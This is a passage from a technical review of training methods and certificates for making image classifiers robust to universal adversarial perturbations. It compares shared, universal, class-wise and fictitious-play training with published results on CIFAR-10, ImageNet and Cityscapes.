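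The upper bound doesn't explain these gains. Training with a budget of 2 limits R_uni only for budgets up to 2, but the search needed a perturbation of 28.1. At that size, a per-example attacker would probably defeat the network on nearly every image, so R_adv would give no useful limit on R_uni. The standard street-scene network shows the same pattern. Mummadi and colleagues trained it with a budget of 8, and a per-example attack succeeded at 11, while the universal attack needed 62.5. Most of the measured protection is therefore an empirical effect of the training, and the inequality R_uni ≤ R_adv doesn't guarantee that it will carry over to a new model.

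In these experiments, raising σ lost less accuracy per unit of universal robustness gained than raising the training budget did. With a training budget of 2, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.9 increased ε_uni(75%) by 4.7 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. With a budget of 8, the same change increased ε_uni(75%) by 10 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Raising the budget from 2 to 8 with σ held at 0.3 increased ε_uni(75%) by 12.5 but lowered accuracy by 8.1 points.

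Results at large training budgets are erratic. With a budget of 26, accuracy without an attack was 61.7% at σ = 0.3 and 68.2% at σ = 0.9, although it should be higher at the lower σ. At σ = 0.3, ε_uni(75%) fell from 56.0 to 48.1 when the budget rose from 18 to 22. Some of this variation may come from the search and some from unstable training.

Mummadi and colleagues also tested a larger network on 200 ImageNet classes. Ordinary training gave 77.6% accuracy and an ε_uni(75%) of 8.4. With adversarial training at σ = 1, raising the training budget from 2 to 26 increased ε_uni(75%) from 20.2 to 32.4 but lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 55.2%. At σ = 0.5, raising the budget from 2 to 10 lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 68.8% and ε_uni(75%) from 17.9 to 13.9, so more adversarial training does not always reduce universal risk.

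### A conflicting result at a budget of 16

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) came to the opposite conclusion in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested standard adversarial training as a baseline for their own defence and found that this baseline gave a CIFAR-10 network no robustness to universal perturbations with an ℓ_∞ budget of 16. Yet in the other experiments, all 36 CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training had an ε_uni(75%) of at least 28.

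| | Mummadi and colleagues | Pérolat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet20 | a modified VGG16 |
| σ | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Per-example training budget | 2 to 26 | not stated |
| Universal search | 200 steps with 16 images each | 20,000 steps with 100 images each |
| Reported measure | smallest budget found for 75% errors | accuracy at a budget of 16 |

Pérolat and colleagues suggest that the attack's budget explains their result, since 16 is large compared with the budgets in most per-example research. But Mummadi and colleagues' networks withstood perturbations larger than 16, at least by the 75% measure. The training budget doesn't obviously explain the result either. Pérolat and colleagues say only that they followed the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, who used a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. With that budget and σ = 0.5, the ResNet20 had an ε_uni(75%) of 42.3.

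Part of the conflict may come from how robustness is measured. A network with an ε_uni(75%) of 42.3 could still have an error rate of 70% at a budget of 16, which many people would call little or no robustness. Even among per-example results, the choice of budget can change which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the usual ℓ_2 budget shifted 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

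The attacks differ much more. One trial of Mummadi and colleagues' search used 3,200 image gradients, less than a single pass through their 5,000 search images. The settings that Pérolat and colleagues list amount to two million. Pérolat and colleagues also average the signs of the gradients for individual images, instead of taking the sign of the average gradient. This gives every image equal weight at each pixel, so a few images with very large gradients can't dominate the search.

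A longer search might well find smaller perturbations for the ResNet20 networks, and this seems the most likely explanation for much of the conflict. Mummadi and colleagues get some support from a second attack, a DeepFool-based search with a fixed budget of 20, under which standard adversarial training again did better than the 2016 defence that trains on precomputed universal perturbations. But that search is often weaker than PGD, so a stronger attack might still find smaller perturbations.

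Mummadi and colleagues also reran Pérolat and colleagues' defence, fictitious play, and found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness similar to the published one. This supports the published results for that defence, but not those for the adversarial training baseline. A direct test would be to run the longer search on both kinds of network at a budget of 16 and report the accuracy. Without that test, the ε_uni values are best treated as optimistic, and the finding of no robustness as applying only to one network and one training set-up.

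### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence also shows large gains, but only against certain kinds of attack. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The attack makes one perturbation using a collection of CLIP image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers, and then uses it against encoders outside the collection.

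Two of the tested encoders, TeCoA and FARE, were adversarially trained with an ℓ_∞ budget of 2/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes both methods as min–max problems in which PGD approximates the inner maximum. TeCoA uses text to guide training, while FARE keeps the encoding of a perturbed image close to the clean image's original encoding. FARE's objective therefore bounds a distance between encodings, which doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

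The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each universal attack removed, averaged over eight datasets. The figures for undefended models are averages over nine encoders for the strongest version of the attack.

| Universal attack | Undefended | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞, budget 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| ℓ_2 | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The ℓ_∞ attack had six times the training budget, so the bound doesn't guarantee this protection either. Adversarial training made almost no difference against a patch, which covers part of the picture. The perturbation set S used in training didn't include patches, so a low ℓ_∞ risk doesn't guarantee protection against them.

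The protection also varied between datasets. TeCoA, whose training used ImageNet, lost 3.0% of its accuracy there under the ℓ_∞ attack but 17.9% on traffic signs. Undefended encoders were also more vulnerable on traffic signs, so the move away from TeCoA's training dataset may not be the only reason. All these figures probably understate the universal risk, because the attacker never searched for perturbations on the tested encoders and could do more damage with access to TeCoA's or FARE's gradients.

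Brief adversarial training on little data seems to work much less well. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* fine-tuned six image networks on at most 5% of their training data. Without a defence, their average accuracy under targeted universal attack was about 12%. Fine-tuning with untargeted PGD raised it only to 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points. Fine-tuning with PGD aimed at the attacker's chosen label, which a defender would not normally know, raised it to 46.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

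The same comparison includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. It reportedly achieved 81.6% accuracy under attack while lowering clean accuracy by 11 points. These figures are hard to reconcile because the six networks began with an average clean accuracy of about 81%, so an 11-point loss would leave about 70%, well below the reported accuracy under attack. The averages may cover different networks, so the result is weak evidence for TRADES.

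The perturbations in this comparison also appear to come from searches on the original networks, before fine-tuning. Such tests can make a defence look much better than it is. When the researchers searched for new perturbations on networks repaired with their own method, the targeted success rate rose from about 3% to 23.6%, and average accuracy under attack fell from about 67% to 48.6%.

An infrared object detector showed the same effect, although the defence was not per-example adversarial training. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), retraining the detector on examples with a universal patch reduced the original patch's success rate from 86.2% to 28.2%. Optimising the patch again for the retrained detector raised the rate to 36.9%.

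## Training methods aimed at universal perturbations

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations fitted to individual images. A universal attacker can't make such perturbations, so if that attacker is the only threat, some of the accuracy lost in training is lost unnecessarily. Training on universal perturbations would match the threat better, but finding a strong one takes many images and many steps, and the most damaging perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Pérolat and colleagues considered it infeasible to run a new search for every training batch. Later methods avoid this by sharing each perturbation among a small group of images or by carrying perturbations over from one batch to the next.

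### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues split every training batch into groups, called heaps, and compute one perturbation for each heap. The number of images in a heap is the sharedness, s. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, a training step goes as follows:

1. Split the batch into 128/s heaps. With s = 64 there are two.
2. Give each heap a random starting perturbation δ in S.
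3. Add δ to every image in the heap, compute the gradient of the capped loss for each image, and average these gradients over the heap. Move each coordinate of δ by half the budget in the direction of the average gradient's sign, and project back into S. Do this four times.
4. Copy the finished δ to all s images in the heap.
5. Change the weights to lower σ times the average loss on the perturbed images plus (1 − σ) times the average loss on the clean ones.

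The next batch starts with new random perturbations. With s = 1, this is standard adversarial training. Larger heaps don't slow training, because each step still needs one gradient per image and averaging the gradients takes almost no time. One pass through the training data took 189 seconds with either method.

A perturbation computed on a batch of 64 images may cause few errors on other images. This doesn't matter for training, which uses each perturbation only on the batch it was computed from.

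### Heap risk and its ordering

Heap risk is the average loss when the attacker sees s random examples at a time and must use one perturbation for all of them:

R_heap(s) = E[ sup over δ in S of (1/s) Σ L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i) ]

The sum runs over s independent draws from D. The heap risks satisfy

R_adv = R_heap(1) ≥ R_heap(2) ≥ R_heap(3) ≥ … ≥ R_uni

The equality on the left holds by definition. On the right, R_heap(s) is at least R_uni because the attacker could use the same δ on every heap.

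Mummadi and colleagues prove the intermediate inequalities for nested heaps, where each heap of 2s images is the union of two heaps of s. If both smaller heaps use the larger heap's worst perturbation, their average loss equals the larger heap's loss. Choosing the worst perturbation for each smaller heap separately cannot lower this average, so R_heap(s) ≥ R_heap(2s). The argument holds for every batch, but only for heap sizes that double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.

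The inequality can fail on a batch when the groups aren't nested. In the toy case with inputs at −1 and +1, the sign classifier and a budget of 1.5, suppose a batch has six inputs in the order +, −, +, −, +, −. Each group of two contains one input of each kind, so the attacker can make the classifier get half of them wrong. Each group of three contains two inputs of one kind, so the attacker can make it get two thirds wrong.

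On average over random batches, the order holds for every s. The proof leaves out one example at a time:

1. Draw s + 1 examples. For any δ, their average loss equals the average of s + 1 smaller averages, each of which leaves out a different example.
2. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, because each smaller heap can have its own worst δ.
3. Each smaller heap consists of s independent draws from D, so its expected supremum is R_heap(s). Taking expectations on both sides gives R_heap(s + 1) ≤ R_heap(s).

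This result comes from stochastic programming, which looks for decisions that work well on average over uncertain future conditions. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove it for a planner who minimises a cost, so their inequalities are reversed. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) states the same chain for maximisation. The proof needs independent draws and a finite mean and variance for the loss under each δ, but the loss doesn't have to be convex or smooth. Mak and colleagues point out that the case of one draw is the older "wait-and-see bound", in which the planner learns the future before deciding. The per-example attacker has the same advantage, since it sees the image before choosing δ.

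In the example with two normal distributions and a budget of 0.5, a heap of two has a risk of 29.9%, the average of two equally likely cases. If both examples have the same label, the attacker shifts both in the harmful direction, and the error rate is 30.9%. If the labels differ, a shift that harms one example helps the other. The attacker can cause at least one error in 52.2% of these heaps and two errors in 5.7%, so the error rate is half the sum of these figures, 28.9%. Moving from single examples to pairs closes only about a twelfth of the gap between R_adv (30.9%) and R_uni (18.8%).

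The gap can close much faster. The table shows heap risks for the two-point toy case and for model B from the previous section, which uses the one coordinate out of ten that an index selects.

| Sharedness s | Two points, budget 1.5 | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (R_adv) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 8 | 63.7% | 24.0% |
| 64 | 55.0% | about 11% |
| R_uni | 50% | 5% |

Standard adversarial training selected model A, which is wrong on 10% of inputs under any attack, over model B, even though B's universal risk is half of A's. A's heap risk is 10% for every s, while B's falls as s grows. At s = 64, B's heap risk is still slightly above 10%, so training on heap risk would select A. At s = 200 it is about 8%, so training would select B.

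The heaps must be random samples of the data. If each heap contained images of only one class, increasing s would lower the risk only to that of an attacker with one perturbation per class, which can be much higher than R_uni. In the two-point example, the risk would stay at 100%.

Shared training has the same limits as standard adversarial training in what it guarantees. Mummadi and colleagues describe the heap bound as typically much tighter than R_adv, but the robustness tests they use to support the method don't measure how tight the bound is.

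### CIFAR-10 results

Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet20 networks with s = 1, 8 and 64, using the same nine budgets and four values of σ for each. At a fixed training budget, a larger s gives higher clean accuracy and usually lower universal robustness. These are the networks with a budget of 14 and σ = 0.7:

| Sharedness s | Accuracy without an attack | ε_uni(75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.0 |
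| 8 | 85.7% | 45.1 |
| 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |

Shared perturbations are weaker than per-example ones, so training a network to withstand them reduces its accuracy less. A fair comparison therefore has to match the networks on accuracy and let the training budget vary.

The network in the last row is the main CIFAR-10 result. Its required perturbation is almost three times the ordinary network's (44.1 against 14.9), and its accuracy is 3.3 percentage points lower. Much of the gain in robustness comes from adversarial training in general. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 4 gives an accuracy of 89.1% and an ε_uni(75%) of 42.1, so sharing adds only 2.0 to the required perturbation and 0.9 points to accuracy. The advantage is larger at an accuracy of about 91.6%, where the best ε_uni(75%) is 38.1 with s = 64 and 31.6 with standard adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues put the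 typical advantage at about 5, but they found no clear gain with s = 8.

These differences are about as large as the irregularities in the results. With s = 64 and σ = 0.5, raising the training budget from 10 to 14 lowers ε_uni(75%) from 38.1 to 37.6 and accuracy from 91.6% to 90.6%. With s = 64 and σ = 0.9, raising the budget from 18 to 22 lowers ε_uni(75%) from 46.1 to 45.3, but raising it again to 26 increases ε_uni(75%) to 54.0. A larger budget should not make a network easier to attack, so noise in the searches for perturbations probably explains part of this. The higher figure in such a pair is more suspect, because a measured ε_uni is only an upper bound. Picking the best points from dozens of networks also favours those whose scores are good by chance.

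Under a second kind of attack, the DeepFool-based search with a fixed budget of 20, networks with s = 64 again had a better combination of accuracy and robustness than those with standard training.

In the same experiments, Mummadi and colleagues tested two earlier defences, one from 2016 and fictitious play. For the first, they computed ten universal perturbations on 10,000 training images, trained the network for five passes on perturbations chosen at random from the ten, and repeated this five times. For fictitious play, they added one perturbation per pass for 45 passes. Both defences did worse than every version of adversarial training, including s = 1. They also took far longer, averaging 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per pass, compared with 189 for adversarial training.

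The DeepFool-based search is slow and presumably took most of that extra time. Pérolat and colleagues instead used gradient steps for fictitious play. Their CIFAR-10 settings amount to 2 million image gradients for each search and 2.56 million for the training between searches, so the search adds about 80% to the computation needed for training. The figure of 3,840 seconds overstates how long fictitious play takes with a modern search.

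### ImageNet and street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network on 200 ImageNet classes, with s = 32. At σ = 1 and a training budget of 10, ε_uni(75%) rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. The evaluation was more thorough than on CIFAR-10 in one respect, because each search step used 10,000 images and the test used all 10,000 validation images.

Here too, standard adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. One network trained this way had an accuracy of 71.8% and an ε_uni(75%) of 23.9. At higher accuracy, sharing makes little difference. A network trained with it has an accuracy of 75.2% and an ε_uni(75%) of 19.7, while one trained without it has 74.8% and 20.2. Sharing helps more clearly at an ε_uni(75%) of 28.9, where the shared network has an accuracy of 70.0% and the standard one 66.7%.

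The irregularities are larger than on CIFAR-10. With s = 32 and σ = 0.5, raising the training budget from 6 to 8 lowered ε_uni(75%) from 17.4 to 12.7, below the 13.4 reached with a budget of 2. Clean accuracy also fell, from 75.5% to 72.8%. Search noise can't explain that fall, though the larger training budget can. Networks with s = 1 and σ = 0.5 show a similar dip at budgets of 8 and 10, which suggests that training itself may be unstable at these settings.

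The largest gain came on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel. Mummadi and colleagues chose one network of each kind with nearly the same performance on clean images. Both scored about 45% on intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area), compared with 49.3% for the undefended network. The targeted attack counted as successful if at least 95% of pixels received the labels of a street scene the attacker had chosen.

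| | Undefended | Standard | Shared, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | none | 8 | 30 |
| σ | none | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Targeted universal attack | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Untargeted universal attack | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Targeted per-example attack | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The last three rows give the smallest budget at which the searches found a successful attack. Compared with the standard network, the network given shared training nearly doubled the budget that universal attacks needed but cut the budget that a per-example attack needed by about half.

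The two networks also differ in training budget and σ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. It does show how much robustness each method offers for a given loss of accuracy, at least for one network of each kind and 16 test images. The reversal under per-example attack also fits Mummadi and colleagues' explanation of the difference between the attacks. Shared perturbations, like universal ones, mostly add new patterns, so training on them protects existing detail less.

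### One perturbation for the whole of training

Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation and update it throughout training. For each batch, universal adversarial training first changes the weights to lower the loss on the images plus the current δ. It then computes the gradient for δ on the same batch with the new weights and applies

δ ← Π_S[ δ + ε · sign(average gradient over the batch) ]

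Training has no inner loop of PGD steps, so it takes about twice as much computation as standard training. The step size is the full budget ε, so if the perturbation δ starts at zero, each coordinate is always −ε, 0 or ε, and two consecutive gradients with the same sign determine its value regardless of earlier ones. The perturbation mostly reflects the last few batches, so Shafahi and colleagues call it "mini-batch universal".

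They tested the method on a Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10 and an ℓ_∞ budget of 8:

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-example, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-example, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The universally trained network is more accurate under attack than the one trained with seven PGD steps, and its training took about a quarter of the computation. It is more accurate under attack because its clean accuracy is higher. The attack lowers its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the PGD-trained network.

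The method also works on the full ImageNet, where a universal budget of 10 is too large for per-example training. Universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% with ordinary training to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, a much deeper network, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

Unlike shared training, this method uses a lower estimate of R_uni. Each weight update uses a δ from earlier batches, which the attacker has not fitted to the new batch. For images not yet used to update the weights or δ, the expected loss is g(δ), which can't exceed R_uni. In shared training, the attacker fits δ to the same images it then perturbs, so an exact search gives a loss at or above R_uni on average. Later passes reuse images, so the weights and δ are no longer exactly independent of them, but overfitting by the weights tends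 to lower the training loss further.

A lower estimate is harmless if δ stays close to the worst perturbation for the current weights. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation updated in small steps can keep up with the changing weights. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose δ is +0.5 and the trainer fits the classifier fully before δ changes. The best cut-off is then 0.5, and the training error is 15.9%, the same as with no attack. An attacker who switches to −0.5 raises the error to 26.1%. If δ then moves to −0.5 and the trainer refits the classifier, the cut-off moves to −0.5 and an attacker can raise the error by the same amount with +0.5. After each fit, the training error is 15.9% but R_uni is 26.1%. A cut-off that stayed at zero would have an R_uni of 18.8%.

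Real training changes the weights gradually, so a δ that can go from one extreme to the other in two steps should reverse before the weights have moved far. A lag can still reduce robustness. Shafahi and colleagues also tried computing the gradients for the weights and δ in the same pass, which takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. As the two algorithms are written, the only difference is that δ now responds to the weights from before the latest update. Accuracy under attack fell from 91.8% to 86.1% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed at 93.5%, and from 42.0% to 28.3% on AlexNet. Each version has only one published result, so chance may explain some of the difference.

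### One perturbation per class

A universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one and found that accuracy fell on every class except "bird". Training on a single perturbation therefore provides little adversarial training for the classes it doesn't harm. Because every image in a batch gets the same δ, the training also covers few directions.

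Their remedy is to keep one perturbation for each class, add it to the training images with that label, and update the weights and all the perturbations together. On a Wide ResNet with a budget of 8, Benz and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
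| Per-example, seven PGD steps | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small images with 100 classes. The attack in the table uses a single perturbation for all classes. On ten ImageNet classes, a wide network trained class-wise had 90.4% accuracy under attack and 91.0% clean accuracy, compared with 81.3% and 89.0% after universal training. The classes that were weakest under attack, such as "cat" and "deer", improved most.

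Benz and colleagues conclude that their CIFAR-10 network is almost immune to universal attack, since it loses only 0.1 points of accuracy. Their attack may have been too weak to show this. It left the ordinary network with 20.2% accuracy, whereas Shafahi's left a similar network with 9.2%. On the ten ImageNet classes, it left the ordinary networks with about 49%. A longer search from several random starts, or one that doesn't use gradients, would be a better test. Benz and colleagues also wrote their own version of universal training because the original code wasn't public, and their version scored about 2 points lower under attack than the published one.

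The class-wise method computes all its gradients in one pass, like Shafahi's lower-compute version, so a lag of one update evidently doesn't always do much harm.

If the perturbations were exact worst cases, the training loss would equal the risk with one shift per class, which lies between R_uni and R_adv. For a two-class linear classifier, this risk equals R_adv, so the resulting bound on R_uni may be no tighter than the one from standard adversarial training. In practice, the perturbations lag behind and fall short of the worst case, so the training loss can be above or below R_uni.

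An attacker can use class-wise perturbations if they know the true class in advance, for example when they put a sticker on a camera that always points at street signs. The camera-sticker experiments by Li and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. Benz and colleagues argue that nobody can use class-wise perturbations as an attack, because choosing the right one requires knowing the true class, but this is correct only for an attacker who faces mixed images. Class-wise training covers the known-class threat directly, whereas R_uni over all classes can be low even when the error rate on one class is high.

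### Training on all past perturbations

In fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. Pérolat and colleagues apply it to universal attacks. One player, the defender, chooses a classifier, and the other, the "conman", chooses a universal perturbation. In each round, the conman looks for the perturbation that does the most damage on average to all past classifiers, and the defender trains a new classifier on all past perturbed copies of the data. After training, the defender picks one of the stored classifiers at random for each use.

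Storing every classifier takes too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues train one network in place of all of them. The practical version alternates between training this network on the stored perturbations and searching for a new perturbation that defeats it. Each stored perturbation takes only as much memory as one image.

Keeping old perturbations prevents the back-and-forth in the example with two normal distributions. Once the collection contains both +0.5 and −0.5 with equal weight, the best cut-off is zero, which gives the lowest possible R_uni. Apart from sampling error, the training loss is still a lower bound on R_uni for any weights, because it averages values of g(δ) that cannot exceed R_uni. It is close to R_uni only if most of the weight is on perturbations that are nearly the worst for the current network.

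The weighting makes that difficult because the stand-in network's objective averages the objectives of all past rounds, so old perturbations count many times and new ones very little. In the tenth round, the clean data carry about 36% of the weight and the newest perturbation 0.9%. A network can also learn to resist the listed perturbations but remain vulnerable to a new one. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that this overfitting explains why defences based on precomputed perturbations give only modest protection.

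A 2025 test in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* supports the suspicion. The researchers fine-tuned six networks on ten precomputed perturbations, with the advantage of knowing the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy didn't change, but average accuracy under attack reached only 47.6%.

Pérolat and colleagues had better results. They measured accuracy under a perturbation computed after each round of training, so the network had never trained on it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, fictitious play gave higher accuracy under attack than either ordinary training or standard adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean images fell between theirs. On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8, its accuracy under attack almost matched the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images.

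The methods use different perturbations in the training loss, so their losses relate differently to R_uni. The table assumes that any search a method runs is exact, that σ = 1 where it applies, and that the network has not been trained on the images.

| Method | Perturbation added to a training image | Expected training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | computed for that image | R_adv, at or above R_uni |
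| Shared adversarial training | computed for its heap | heap risk, at or above R_uni |
| Universal adversarial training | left over from earlier batches | at or below R_uni |
| Class-wise training | left over, one for each class | either side of R_uni |
| Fictitious play | any from the stored list | at or below R_uni |

### Methods from 2024 and 2025

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) derives a different series of upper bounds on R_uni. For a given k, it considers only the perturbations in S that cause errors on at least k inputs, finds the highest loss that any of them causes on each input, and averages these losses over the inputs. This average is an upper bound on R_uni for every k up to k*, the number of inputs on which the worst universal perturbation causes errors, and it never increases as k rises.

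These bounds can be much looser than heap risk because each input still gets its own worst perturbation from the permitted list. In Model B, for example, each of the twenty harmful shifts causes errors on 5% of inputs, so with equal numbers of each kind of input, all twenty are on the list even at k = k*. Every input has a shift that causes an error, so the bound is 100%, whereas heap risk falls towards the true value of 5% as s grows.

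In practice, Xu and Singh use k = 2 and an approximation, in which they compute a perturbation for each image in a batch and then train each image on the perturbations made for the others. This constrains the network less than training each image against its own worst perturbation, and clean accuracy was up to 10.3 percentage points higher than with earlier methods of the same type. The aim is a network whose robustness can be proved, as the next section discusses.

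*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes another method that doesn't use a single perturbation for all classes. Its premise is that a universal perturbation contains parts aimed at other classes, and that training on these unnecessary parts bends the decision boundary more sharply around the images, causing further errors. The method makes separate perturbations for each class, and runs the attack and the weight updates in parallel to save time. According to the survey, it had higher accuracy under universal attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier methods and took fewer resources to train.

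*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that these perturbations make a few units dominate the deep layers of a network. To measure this, it converts a layer's activations into shares p that add up to one and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few units dominate. For each training image, democratic training searches for a small change that lowers the entropy, then trains the network to give the correct label despite that change. It does this without computing a universal perturbation.

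Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. The repair took 19 minutes on average and used at most 5% of the training data. The perturbations appear to have been found on the original networks, so these figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who searches again after the repair. The training loss has no fixed relation to R_uni, because the change that lowers entropy most may not be the one that raises the loss most.

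### Choosing a method

The choice of training method depends mainly on whether the attacker can see the input before acting. If so, standard adversarial training is safer, even if universal attacks are also likely. On Cityscapes, the network trained with shared adversarial training had only about half the per-example robustness of the one trained with standard adversarial training, and there is no evidence that methods that maintain a running perturbation would do better.

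If the attacker can't adapt to each input, training with a shared or running perturbation preserves more clean accuracy than per-example training. This difference matters most with large perturbation budgets and many classes. On CIFAR-100, per-example training reduced the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy by 21.4 points, while class-wise training reduced it by 4.8. Class-wise training best matches an attacker who knows which class will be in front of the camera. For that attacker, the evaluation should report results for the worst class separately.

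The computing costs, relative to ordinary training, are roughly these:

| Method | Cost per training step |
|---|---|
| Universal, simultaneous updates | 1 |
| Class-wise | 1 |
| Universal, alternating updates | 2 |
| Fictitious play with a gradient search | 2, averaged over a round |
| Standard or shared, four PGD steps | 6 |

The last figure includes four gradients for the attack and two for training on perturbed and clean images. Benz and colleagues state that shared training is 20 times slower than ordinary training, which is hard to reconcile with those settings. A developer with enough compute for standard adversarial training can switch to shared training without needing more.

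None of these papers compares shared training directly with universal or class-wise training. Mummadi and colleagues report the budget needed for 75% errors, while Shafahi and colleagues and Benz and colleagues report accuracy at a budget of 8. The networks differ too, so the published figures don't show which method is best. Class-wise training is a reasonable first candidate when computing time is short, because it needs little computation and had the best scores in its own comparison. When there is time for it, shared training is the better-founded choice, because its objective is in principle an upper bound on universal risk and a low training loss is less likely to be due to a weak attack.

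For shared training, s = 32 or 64 is a sensible start. Mummadi and colleagues found diminishing returns above 64 in preliminary CIFAR-10 tests. The training budget should be higher than for standard training, because reusing a budget chosen for standard training would miss much of the possible robustness. The developer can raise the budget until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 14 with s = 64 reduced accuracy about as much as a budget of 4 with s = 1.

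## Certifying a limit on universal risk

Attacks give lower bounds on R_uni, while a certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no perturbation in S can push accuracy below a stated value. Most existing certificates cover per-example attacks. For these, a verifier takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget makes the network's answer wrong. The network's certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the verifier succeeds.

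Per-example certificates also limit universal risk. If a verifier proves that 60 of 100 images are classified correctly under every δ in S, no universal perturbation can cause errors on more than the other 40. But this limit is loose. In the example with two normal distributions and a budget of 0.5, even a perfect per-example verifier could only prove that R_uni is at most 30.9%, while its actual value is 18.8%. To prove a tighter limit, a verifier has to use the fact that all inputs share the same δ.

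### Putting the shared perturbation into the proof

Zeng and colleagues developed the first certificate of this kind. It applies to a sample of n images and an ℓ_∞ budget of ε, and it has four steps.

1. For each image x_i and each wrong class j, take the margin m_ij(δ), the network's score for the correct class minus its score for class j when the input is x_i + δ. The network is right when all the margins are positive.
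2. Replace the network's bent parts with straight lines. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If perturbations in S can give z either sign, the output is still at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. A second line limits it from above.
3. Combine these lines layer by layer into one linear bound per margin, m_ij(δ) ≥ a_ij·δ + b_ij, which holds for every δ in S.
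4. Find the δ in S that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds positive.

A per-example verifier of the same type replaces step 4 with a separate minimization of each bound over S. The minimum of a_ij·δ + b_ij is b_ij − ε‖a_ij‖_1, where ‖a_ij‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Each bound has its own worst δ, so the images no longer share one.

Step 4 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It minimises (1/n) Σ q_i, where q_i is 1 if image i still has its proof under δ and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints are:

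- For each image, one switch s_ij equals 1 and the others equal 0. The switch marks the wrong class with the lowest bound.
- The marked bound lies between −M(1 − q_i) and M·q_i, where M is a constant larger than any bound can be.
- Every coordinate of δ is between −ε and ε.

The second constraint means that q_i can be 0 only if the lowest bound for image i is zero or negative. The solver therefore has to find one δ that makes this bound zero or negative for many images at once. The minimum is a certified accuracy for the sample, and subtracting the margin described earlier extends it to D.

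For 100 images and ten classes, the program has 1,000 integer variables, regardless of the network's size. An exact encoding of the network would need one for every ReLU whose input can change sign, for each image. Given the same linear bounds, the shared certificate is never lower than the per-example one, because a per-example proof for an image holds for every δ.

### A case with two examples

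Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose score is

s(x) = ReLU(x − 2.4) + ReLU(−x − 2.4) − 0.2

The classifier predicts "outer" if the score is positive, meaning x is more than 2.6 from zero, and "inner" otherwise. The two examples are x = 3 and x = −3, both labeled "outer", and the budget is 1. Since there are only two classes, the score is the margin.

Near x = 3, the second hidden unit always outputs 0, while the input to the first is 0.6 + δ, which can have either sign. With slope α = 1, the margin is at least 0.4 + δ. By symmetry, the margin at x = −3 is at least 0.4 − δ.

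| δ | Margin at x = 3 | Lower bound | Margin at x = −3 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

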